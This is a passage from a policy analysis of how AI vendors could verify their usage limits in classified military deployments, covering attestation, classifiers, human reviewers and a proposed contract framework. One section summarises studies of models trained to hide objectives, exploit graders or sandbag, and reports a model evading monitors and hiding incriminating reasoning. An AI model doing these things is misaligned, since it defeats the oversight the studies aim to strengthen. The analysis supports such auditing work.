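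Michael also said that in a negotiating session in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Such a call would let Anthropic consider an unusual use before it happened, but a commander with an operation under way would have to wait for a civilian in San Francisco to answer.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to this worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. National Law Review's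 *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the ruling could let the government exclude a software supplier for very ordinary features, such as the ability to send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

If they are right, OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic was, because OpenAI says it can filter requests to a live system and update the filters, and Anthropic could do neither. Yet the department's amendment with OpenAI is dated 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Perhaps the department doesn't mind a supplier having this power if it trusts the supplier, or perhaps OpenAI has less power inside the classified network than its post suggests. The California case offers some support for the first explanation, because the government conceded there that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and based its case on a lack of trust in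 Anthropic. A supplier that relies on the department's trust would know that it might lose that trust by blocking the wrong request.

Wei and Shu defend the customer's side without assuming bad faith by anyone. They argue that a state is answerable for what its armed forces do, so it should control the model version, the refusal rules, the logs and the final approval of any action. The vendor's model would be a replaceable part of a system the state owns. They would test a purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Their argument is conceptual, but it identifies a real conflict. The vendor cannot independently verify its red lines if the state alone holds the logs and sets the refusal rules, but letting the vendor enforce those red lines against the state's wishes would deny the state the control that Wei and Shu want for it.

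### Suspending a model and returning to an earlier one

A vendor's right to terminate a contract does not let it delete a model from the customer's computers. President Trump's order of 27 February gave the department up to six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime. The department therefore kept using a model whose maker it had called a national security risk. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, but it could not have switched off the deployed copies sooner itself.

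Military customers also want to choose when a model changes. Wei and Shu want customers to control both pinning (staying on one version) and rollback (returning to an earlier one), since even a well-meant update can change the errors a model makes or the requests it will accept. A unit that has tested its maintenance tool for a month has good reason not to want the model replaced right afterward.

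Pinning can delay or prevent safety fixes. Suppose researchers find a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals. In its own cloud, the vendor can fix the fault and withdraw the old version for everyone. On a classified network, the old version keeps running until the customer tests and accepts the new one, and a customer who dislikes the new refusals can keep the old version or return to it. An FDE can explain why the update matters but cannot install it without permission.

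Someone must also decide in advance what happens if a classifier crashes. The system can stop answering until the classifier works again (failing closed) or keep answering without it (failing open). Wei and Shu accept that failing closed may be safer, but consider it brittle if the military has no other model to use.

The parties could reduce the conflict by separating the vendor's power to monitor use of the model from its power to stop that use. If the vendor's cleared staff could read the scores from a monitor like the one in Claude Gov, they would detect some misuse without any risk of a shutdown in battle. The contract could then let the vendor suspend a particular use only after a notice period, so that no operation would lose the model without warning. That would address the fear Michael expressed on 17 March, but it would not stop a harmful use that was over before the notice period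 ended.

### Whether autonomous weapons need a model on board

OpenAI gives its hosting rule one specific job. Its cloud deployment, it wrote, would not permit "powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The argument is that a weapon which acts alone must carry its own decision-maker, so a model that never leaves the data centre cannot be that decision-maker. A system with its parts in two places shows the difficulty:

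1. Surveillance aircraft send images of an area to a data centre on a classified network.
2. A program passes the images to OpenAI's model through the API and asks for every vehicle that matches a description, with coordinates, in order of importance.
3. The model returns a list of twelve vehicles.
4. Ordinary software sends the list to twelve drones, and no person reviews it.
5. Each drone flies to its coordinates, finds the vehicle with its own small image-recognition program, which another company made, and attacks.

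The department has kept the cloud-only rule because OpenAI's weights never leave the data centre, but OpenAI's model has still chosen every target. An autonomous weapon is usually understood as one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, the data centre and the drones together are an autonomous weapon, so step 4 crosses OpenAI's red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

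In this example, the hosting rule protects none of the three red lines. It keeps the model off the drones, so an enemy cannot recover the weights from a wreck and the model cannot act as the pilot. OpenAI does not claim that the rule limits surveillance. It listed cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about weapons, but not about surveillance.

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that a model in a data centre would respond too slowly to steer a drone through the last moments of an attack on a moving vehicle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If an image takes five seconds to reach the data centre, pass through a large model and come back as an instruction, the drone has travelled about 140 metres. Enemies also jam radio links, and a drone that depends on a data centre for instructions is useless once the link fails. Armed forces that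 want weapons to keep working despite jamming therefore have to put the decision-making on board, and OpenAI is right that its agreement does not supply a model for that.

But choosing targets is usually less urgent than hitting them. A list of parked vehicles may stay accurate for minutes, and a list of radar stations for days. The model can therefore finish its part before the drones take off, while the link still works. Losing the link after takeoff makes human control harder, because nobody can recall the drones. If OpenAI suspended the service then, it would prevent the next list but not the attack already under way.

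OpenAI can also answer that it never relied on hosting alone, since the contract has a separate clause on autonomous weapons. The clause may well cover the example, but the protection would then come from the clause rather than the hosting rule. It would also apply only if the law or department policy required human control of that kind of weapon.

Cloud hosting helps indirectly because OpenAI could run a classifier on the request in step 2, which it could not expect to do on a drone. Yet a request to list vehicles and their coordinates looks the same whether the result is used for a traffic map or a strike. The decisive step comes later, in software that OpenAI may not have written. Wei and Shu propose that the customer build its systems so that a model's output can never directly trigger an attack. An engineer who had worked on the connection in step 4 could tell whether the department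 had done that. But if the model's list went into a shared database that the drone software read separately, the engineer might never learn of the connection.

### Proving which model and filters are running

A vendor can use remote attestation to check whether its safeguards are still in place without reading the customer's prompts. In remote attestation, one computer proves to another what software it has loaded. The proof relies on digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the contents of files, so altering a file changes its fingerprint.

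The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the server starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights and the classifier. The checker sends the server a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign both the number and the fingerprints. The checker then confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with those of the vendor's released version. The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

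If an administrator had removed the classifier, the fingerprints would no longer match. But attestation would not detect a second copy of the model on another server with no classifier. To prevent that, the vendor can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to servers that pass the check. Attestation would still not reveal what users ask or what they do with the answers.

Attestation suits a classified network because the signed report contains fingerprints and no intelligence. If the government allowed it, an FDE could run the check inside the network and bring out a one-word result. The engineer would need an account on the server but would not need to know about any operation. OpenAI did not mention attestation in its February post.

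Companies already sell part of this technology as confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's own administrators while a chip processes it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported that the versions for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. This was a serious limit because the largest models need several, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove it.

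Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger system, which was still a design when they published it. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could prove what the chip was running or enforce rules, such as allowing a certain model to run only with specified safeguards or only while a licence remained valid. With such chips, a vendor could keep its filters in place even on a customer's air-gapped servers.

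The licence would also build into the hardware the wartime switch that the department fears. Petrie and colleagues try to meet such objections by letting anyone inspect the design and letting the parties choose who sets the rules, which could be the chip's owner alone. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. They are least hopeful about weapons in the field. A chip in a drone could prove which limits its software contained, but they say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody replaces the chip once a conflict begins.

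## Which limits on use embedded staff could verify

Remote attestation can prove which model and filters a server has loaded, but someone could still cross OpenAI's red lines with the correct model and every filter running. To detect that, a reviewer would need to know what users asked, where their data came from, what legal authority they had, whether a person made the decision, and what happened to the model's answer. An embedded engineer can find out some of these things but has almost no way to find out others.

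### Turning the red lines into checkable claims

The table breaks each red line into the facts that would show whether the department had kept to it.

| Fact to establish | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | High-stakes automated decisions | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and filters | Is the filter for bulk personal data on? | Is the filter for targeting requests on? | Is the filter for scoring people on? | Server configuration |
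| What users asked | Who lives where, or who met whom? | What to attack? | Whom to reward or penalise? | Prompt logs |
| Source of the data | Does it cover Americans, and who collected or sold it? | Which sensors supplied it? | Which personal records went in? | The workflow, if an FDE connected the source; otherwise the customer's purchase and collection records |
| Legal authority | Is there a court order or a foreign intelligence purpose? | Does policy require human control of this weapon? | Does a rule require an official's approval? | The customer's legal files |
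| Human decision | Did someone have a reason to look at each person? | Did someone judge each target? | Did an official judge each case? | Approval steps in the workflow, and the customer's records of each decision |
| Use of the output | Did anyone keep files on Americans? | Did a weapon receive the list? | Did somebody lose a job or a clearance? | The customer's case files and operational records |

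Prompt logs are the obvious evidence, but the vendor may not have any. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the vendor keeps no copy of prompts or answers. A draft federal contract clause would restrict vendors further by counting inputs, outputs, metadata and logs as "Government Data", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The draft exempts purely technical data that reveals nothing about usage, but does not define the boundary. A count of server crashes would presumably be exempt, but a count of prompts flagged by a surveillance filter would reveal what users had tried to do, so an engineer might need the government's permission to send even that number to OpenAI.

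A record of human approval shows only that someone pressed a button. If an officer approves 300 proposed targets in an hour, an engineer with the timestamps could work out that the officer spent an average of 12 seconds on each. The timestamps would not show whether the officer opened the image or knew that there was a school next to the target. Someone in the room might notice, and this is one of the few areas where being on site provides evidence that no log contains.

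OpenAI's contract clauses are narrower than its public red lines and harder to verify. An engineer who found that nobody approved a weapon's attacks would know that the red line had been violated. To call it a breach of contract, the engineer would also need to know whether law or policy required human control of that weapon. High-stakes decisions raise the same problem. Suppose a tool scores civilian employees as security risks and automatically suspends network access for anyone above a threshold. An engineer who worked on the tool could see that no official reviews the suspensions, but only the department's lawyers could say whether a rule requires review.

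### An analyst with a purchased location dataset

Mobile apps record where phones go, and data brokers sell the records. Each row of a typical file gives an advertising identifier (a code that stands for one phone), a time and a pair of coordinates, but no name. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data and that Project Maven now takes in phone locations as well as drone and satellite images. They add that much of the data the military buys may include information about Americans.

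OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies will not use its service, so suppose the analyst works for a combatant command. The analyst uploads a month of records for 5,000 phones and asks the model to summarise where each phone is at night, where it goes by day and which other phones it comes near.

The analyst could type exactly the same words whether the phones were near a militia's weapons depot in a foreign port or at a protest outside an air base in Ohio. Identifying the depot's suppliers for the command is ordinary foreign intelligence, but identifying the protest's organisers is surveillance of Americans with purchased data, which the wording that OpenAI announced on 2 March forbids even if the purchase was legal.

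A filter could separate these two files by checking whether the coordinates fall inside the United States. It would be cheap to build, although it would fail if another program had replaced the coordinates with labels such as "site 14" before the model received them. It also would not help with a harder case. Suppose that forty of the phones in the foreign port belong to American aid workers. If the analyst is looking for the militia's suppliers, the aid workers are in the summary by accident. If the analyst chose that port because the aid workers had criticised the command, the summary is deliberate monitoring of Americans. The prompt, the file and the answer are identical, and so are the logs. (The published wording also leaves some doubt about whether monitoring Americans abroad counts as "domestic" surveillance.)

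To tell these cases apart, an engineer would have to know:

- Who owns the phones. The place where a phone spends the night often gives this away, but somebody would have to look up the addresses.
- What the command ordered from the broker. The purchase order might show whether it wanted every phone near the depot or every phone near the aid workers' office.
- What question the analyst was answering. OpenAI's contract requires intelligence work to comply with directives that call for "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which somebody should have written down.
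- Which body of law the command was acting under.
- What the command did with the information about the forty Americans.

The legal question is difficult even for lawyers. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Title 10 of the US Code generally governs military operations, and Title 50 covert action and covert intelligence gathering. According to a colleague's post, OpenAI's head of national security said the contract does not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence agencies. But legal scholars say the line between the two is increasingly blurred, and a military body acting under Title 10 could analyse the same purchased data.

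With some effort, the engineer could work out from the file who owns the phones. The other answers are in the customer's purchasing, tasking, legal and case records. The engineer could also ask the analyst, but an analyst misusing the tool would probably give the same answer as one who was not.

Engineers would be more likely to detect a large programme. If a command ran this prompt on files from forty American cities, anyone with access to the prompts and files would notice. That makes OpenAI's red line easier to verify, since it concerns mass surveillance, but engineers could easily miss a few searches aimed at particular critics.

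### What a clearance does not provide

Even with a Top Secret clearance, the engineer would need the customer's agreement to see any of these records. In the Ohio case, the officials who rule on need to know would be deciding whether to let a vendor's employee investigate their own command. Some programmes are also compartmented, which means that officials keep a list of the people who may know about the programme and brief each of them individually. Sometimes even the programme's existence is secret. An engineer could maintain a model for a year without learning that a compartmented programme in the same building was using it too.

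An engineer who discovered a violation might be unable to tell OpenAI. People who receive clearances sign nondisclosure agreements with the government, and telling an uncleared manager or company lawyer can be a crime. The engineer could lawfully go to the department's inspector general, but that office is part of the department and looks mainly for illegality, waste and abuse, so it might not pursue a lawful use that crosses OpenAI's red line. Telling OpenAI's cleared researchers might be better, if they have a need to know for the same programme and someone above them can act on what they hear.

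Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, acknowledged in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that classified settings can make abuse much harder to detect. He wrote that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. Snowden was an embedded contractor, employed by Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii. His technical access let him see what the agency was doing, but he told the public by leaking documents, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. A vendor cannot rely on its engineers to leak documents as a safeguard.

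Another company's software may also sit between the user and the model. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which Toh and Ayoub describe as a central point of access to the military's data sources, with AI tools for analysing them. If such a program calls OpenAI's model, the request may arrive under the program's account instead of the analyst's, and contain a fragment of a table with no indication of its source. Palantir's engineers would have connected the data and designed the screens. OpenAI's engineers might verify that their model had answered 10,000 requests properly without knowing what Palantir's software had assembled from the answers.

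### What engineers can verify well

Engineers have good evidence when they can run a test themselves or read code they helped write. An engineer with an account on the server can confirm which model and filters are running and read the history of changes to the settings. These checks take minutes and would show whether someone had switched off a filter, which is the simplest way around it.

The engineer can also send the system a fixed set of forbidden requests every week, such as the analyst's prompt with an invented location file from Ohio. If the filter blocked 95 of 100 requests last month and blocks 60 now, the engineer knows that something has changed without reading anyone's real work. The same method works for accuracy. If a new version of the model starts to confuse two similar vehicles, the engineer who wrote the tests may find out before the unit that relies on the model.

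An engineer who helps design a workflow can also object to misuse before it begins. If asked to write the code that suspends an employee whose score passes the threshold, the engineer can ask what it is for and refuse. The department has its own programmers and other contractors, so a refusal may only delay the work, but at least one person at the vendor would know about the request. The engineer would get no such warning about the location file in the example, because it was an ordinary upload.

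### Turner's framework for government contracts

In March 2026, while Google was considering its own classified agreement, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted contract terms meant to supply some of the missing evidence. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the 25-page proposal, but that they never gave him an assessment. Google signed in late April, and Turner resigned. According to a press report he quotes, Google's contract says in part that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considers that wording non-binding. He has since published a version of his proposal that any AI company could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

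Turner's framework has two standards. One forbids using a company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets, unless an identifiable and accountable person forms an independent judgment about each attack. It applies even if the model is only one component, so it would cover a model in a data centre that picks targets for drones. A system fails if it produces recommendations too fast for people to evaluate properly. Reviewers would consider how many recommendations each person handles and how long each decision takes. Automated defences against incoming weapons are exempt.

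The other standard forbids turning bulk data into profiles of individuals, unless somebody has already identified each person as a subject of investigation based on specific facts. It expressly covers purchased location data. This would make the location example much easier to judge, because the analyst's intention would no longer matter. The command could not use the Ohio file without a judge's approval for each person. It could search the foreign file for unknown suppliers only as part of an authorised military operation in an area of active armed conflict, and the aid workers would keep the stronger protections for Americans even if their data was in the file by accident. A reviewer with the prompt and the file could check most of this, but not which phones belong to Americans. However, the standard would also rule out some foreign intelligence work that is lawful today.

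Turner would allow sensitive uses only where the company can supervise them. Any use that touches either standard would have to run in the company's own cloud, or on the customer's premises with a live connection to the company. The company would monitor usage and could suspend service within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion. Air-gapped sites would get only narrow models, for tasks such as translation or maintenance, with licences that expire after 12 months. Taken literally, these rules would keep the company's models out of targeting and surveillance work on SIPRNet and JWICS. Turner does not provide for the company's own cleared staff to operate a data centre inside such a network, though that might preserve most of the same powers.

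Cleared company staff would have enough access to the deployment to assess compliance. If the customer obstructed them and did not restore access, the company would suspend service within 15 days. OpenAI has not published a comparable right for its engineers.

If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company's lawyers and cleared reviewers would have to see the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. An engineer in the location example would need the same documents. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then verify compliance. Turner says very little about this auditor, including what records the auditor could demand and who would receive the findings.

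Inside the company, a seven-member Review Body would assess sensitive contracts before signature, normally within ten business days. Four members would come from AI research, two from the public-sector business and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body could not block a contract, and the chief scientist or chief executive could overrule it, but an annual report would tell the company's AI employees how often that had happened. Its only binding power would be that nobody could remove the monitoring or suspension tools without its approval.

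To address secrecy, Turner also proposes that two or three members of the Review Body hold Top Secret clearances, examine the classified details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary, for example that a system does not meet the standard for human control. An engineer on a classified programme could report a concern to one of these members or to cleared support staff. The engineer could also ask whether the deployment was compliant, and could stop working on it without penalty if the company's leaders had overruled a finding against it.

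This arrangement depends on Turner's claim that the reviewers' conclusions are the company's own judgments and that the government has no authority to classify them. That claim is doubtful, because saying that a particular system fails the standard could reveal what the system does, and the government normally decides whether a conclusion drawn from classified material is classified. Turner anticipates this dispute and proposes that the company pay for an outside lawyer to advise the reviewer. The reviewer could stay silent if the lawyer confirmed a real legal risk.

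### Objections to the framework

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would probably have refused his terms and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that showing independence earlier might have helped Google form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon had agreements with eight companies by May, so the coalition would have needed to form quickly and include firms that had shown little interest in one.

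One commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* objected that Turner's effort was a petition, not enforced governance, and that people should invest in enforceable laws. Another replied that the petition asked for policies that would have put DeepMind's existing principles into effect. The reply is fair, but the objection still partly holds. Even if Google had adopted the framework, its leaders could have overruled every finding, or dissolved the Review Body after giving employees 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

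Hassabis had expressed a more general doubt in a book about DeepMind that Turner quotes. Discussing earlier negotiations with Google, he said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and he thought people who set principles years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. Turner replies that an executive who relies on personal influence faces the same pressure with less transparency. The reported terms of Google's deal support Turner, since they contain no binding limit that Hassabis's influence could have secured.

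Under the framework, the company would have grounds to end the contract if the Review Body confirmed a violation, but it would be difficult to act on them. A comment on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* quotes Jessica Tillipman, the government contracts specialist, as saying that a contractor generally cannot terminate just because the government has breached. The commenter adds that a company that terminated and then lost in court could owe very large damages. The company would therefore need evidence that could persuade a judge, and a one-sentence unclassified summary would not be enough. An "other transaction agreement" could make Turner's terms enforceable, but only if the department agreed to sign them. Lawfare explains that the parties to such an agreement also negotiate the procedure for disputes.

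The framework would also give outsiders little to check. The annual report would go to employees, and the company would treat the findings as privileged legal records, which it could disclose selectively in its own defence. Turner presents this as a reason for companies to adopt the framework. He cites a 2026 appeals court decision upholding a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison, and argues that a record of careful review would help an AI company answer a similar claim. Embedded engineers complicate that argument because a court might treat what they saw as known to the company, so a company worried about liability might prefer them to see less.

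Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls on legislators to create independent technical bodies with security clearances and the authority to verify that contractual safeguards work in classified deployments. These bodies would need the same legal and operational files that a forward-deployed engineer cannot demand, but a statute could grant them access without any vendor having to risk a contract.

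## What experiments show about classifiers, access and human reviewers

Even an inspector with a security clearance and full legal powers would need the same things as an embedded engineer: enough access to examine the model, a classifier to pick out suspicious requests, and people to read what it flags. Researchers have tested each of these using open models, commercial traffic and survey volunteers, but none of the tests took place on a classified network.

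### Finding what a model hides

An engineer may have to check the model as well as its users. Someone could have trained it to favour one country or to deliberately do badly at certain tasks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover such training. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then examined the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find it.

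Access probably made the difference, but one failure is weak evidence because the fourth team may also have been unlucky. The successful teams could both search the training data and examine the model's internals, which *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats as separate methods. The overall result does not show which method they needed more.

A larger follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), suggests that access to the weights alone may not help much. It used 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

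With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. That rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second AI model write many different fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate clues, but the agent ignored them or could not tell them from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable investigator might have used them better.

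*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and two partners. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The opposing team had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

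The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single worked example restored both sandbaggers' full ability, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models cannot yield a reliable detection rate.

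An engineer who has logs but no weights is worse off than any of these investigators, because they could choose their own questions and logs contain only what users happened to ask. If a model gives slanted answers about one country, the slant won't appear in the logs of a unit that uses the model for maintenance reports. The figure for an engineer reading logs is therefore presumably lower than 35.5%. An account that let the engineer send test prompts would close part of the gap.

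Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A log that includes this reasoning is more useful than one with answers alone, though the reasoning may be becoming less valuable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall.

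The engineer's lack of access to the model's weights matters less if OpenAI has them. OpenAI can audit the model at headquarters with all its tools before delivery, and the engineer then only has to confirm that the same model is running inside the network. This doesn't work if the department trains the model further on classified material, because headquarters could not examine the new version. An engineer on site might then be the only person from the company who could query it.

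Government testers, by contrast, can lack access to a model's weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not share its weights, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the publication that the government could do "a lot more" with the weights than it can by using the model.

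Weights matter much less for enforcing OpenAI's red lines, which concern what people do with an honest model.

### How often classifiers catch a forbidden request

OpenAI has promised to use classifiers to verify that its red lines are not crossed, but the most detailed recent measurements of classifiers come from Anthropic and concern a different subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system trained to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

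The system's first stage is a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. It checks every answer as the model writes it and sends suspicious conversations to the second stage, a separate classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

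The 0.05% counts every flagged request, and some of those may have been real attempts to get weapons advice. Mistaken flags were therefore at most 0.05% of the traffic, but the figure is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a filter flags by mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues measured detection on about 7,000 conversations in which hired testers had tried to get weapons information. They set the probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, and about 1.4% of the attacks still succeeded against the best version. Testers then spent roughly 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attacks against the complete system and found one serious weakness. The older filters had failed more often, mainly because they judged questions and answers separately and missed harm that was visible only in the two together.

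The probe reads activity inside the model, so on a classified network it has to run on the same servers as the model. Each new model also needs a probe fitted to it.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the first version of Anthropic's system, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% for harmless chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26.05% for those written for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. The expert questions are probably the better guide to a military command. Its analysts ask about people, places and targets all day, mostly lawfully, so almost all the traffic through a surveillance filter would resemble the forbidden category.

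A published rate can also go out of date within months. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers had triggered on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark, and that this fell to 5% with the new model. An engineer who quotes a rate to a customer needs to know which version it describes.

AISI's public findings measure how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But testers could still bypass every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Needing several hours is an obstacle to a casual user, but it would not stop someone who works with the model every day for a year.

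OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for Astra cover biology, violence and cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests attack the model without the classifiers that protect it in normal service, so the results reflect its safety training rather than the filters OpenAI would run for the department.

None of these figures covers surveillance or targeting, and there is good reason not to apply them there. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so researchers can judge an answer by reading it. But they can't tell from the wording alone whether the analyst's request about 5,000 phones is lawful. Researchers could test a filter on invented location files, half from Ohio and half from abroad, and measure how often it tells them apart. That would cover the easy cases, but even a better classifier can't supply facts that are missing from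 the prompt.

### How people use a machine's advice

OpenAI's contract clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions depend on human control or approval where the rules require it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can make that approval a weak safeguard. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

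Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

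In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison includes only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
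|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the more useful measure of automation bias because the first row also includes trials in which the advice was right. By either measure, the cadets showed automation bias less than half as often as the public.

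Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were students with no commander waiting for an answer.

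One finding supports having engineers on site. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public made almost no such distinction. If officers respond as the cadets did, an engineer who tells a unit plainly which tasks the model has not been tested on could reduce misplaced trust, even without the power to stop anything.

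Participants in both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Either mistake can be fatal. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which identification errors by the automated Patriot missile system, and crews' habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths.

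The experiment is less informative about a reviewer who checks flagged prompts. Participants always received a recommendation before they could reconsider, so the experiment could not measure how often people miss something because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer who reads only flagged prompts will miss every prompt the classifier should have flagged but didn't. Right and wrong advice were also about equally common, which gave participants a reason to stay alert.

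Real errors are usually rarer, and people seem to be less careful when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a model name the right vehicle 500 times is therefore poorly prepared to catch its first mistake.

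### How many reviewers a classifier needs

Flags are useful only if someone has time to read them. The workload depends on numbers that neither OpenAI nor the department has published, so the inputs below are assumptions. Suppose users send 1,000,000 prompts a week, 10 of which are violations, and the classifier detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts.

- True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
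- False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total to review: about 1,009

If each flag takes 10 minutes to review, the work takes about 168 hours a week, enough to occupy four people full time. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real violation. A reviewer handling 250 flags a week would see about two real violations, and after dismissing more than a hundred false alarms in a row, might easily dismiss the next flag even if it is real.

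The false-positive rate drives almost all of the work. This table changes that rate and keeps every other assumption the same.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Flags a week | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 109 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 168 | 4 |
| 1% | 10,009 | 1,668 | 42 |

The classifier's detection rate hardly affects the reviewers' workload. If the classifier caught only 50% of violations instead of 90%, reviewers would have four fewer flags to read each week, saving 40 minutes, but the classifier would miss five violations instead of one. A manager who tracked only the queue length would not notice that the classifier had become much worse.

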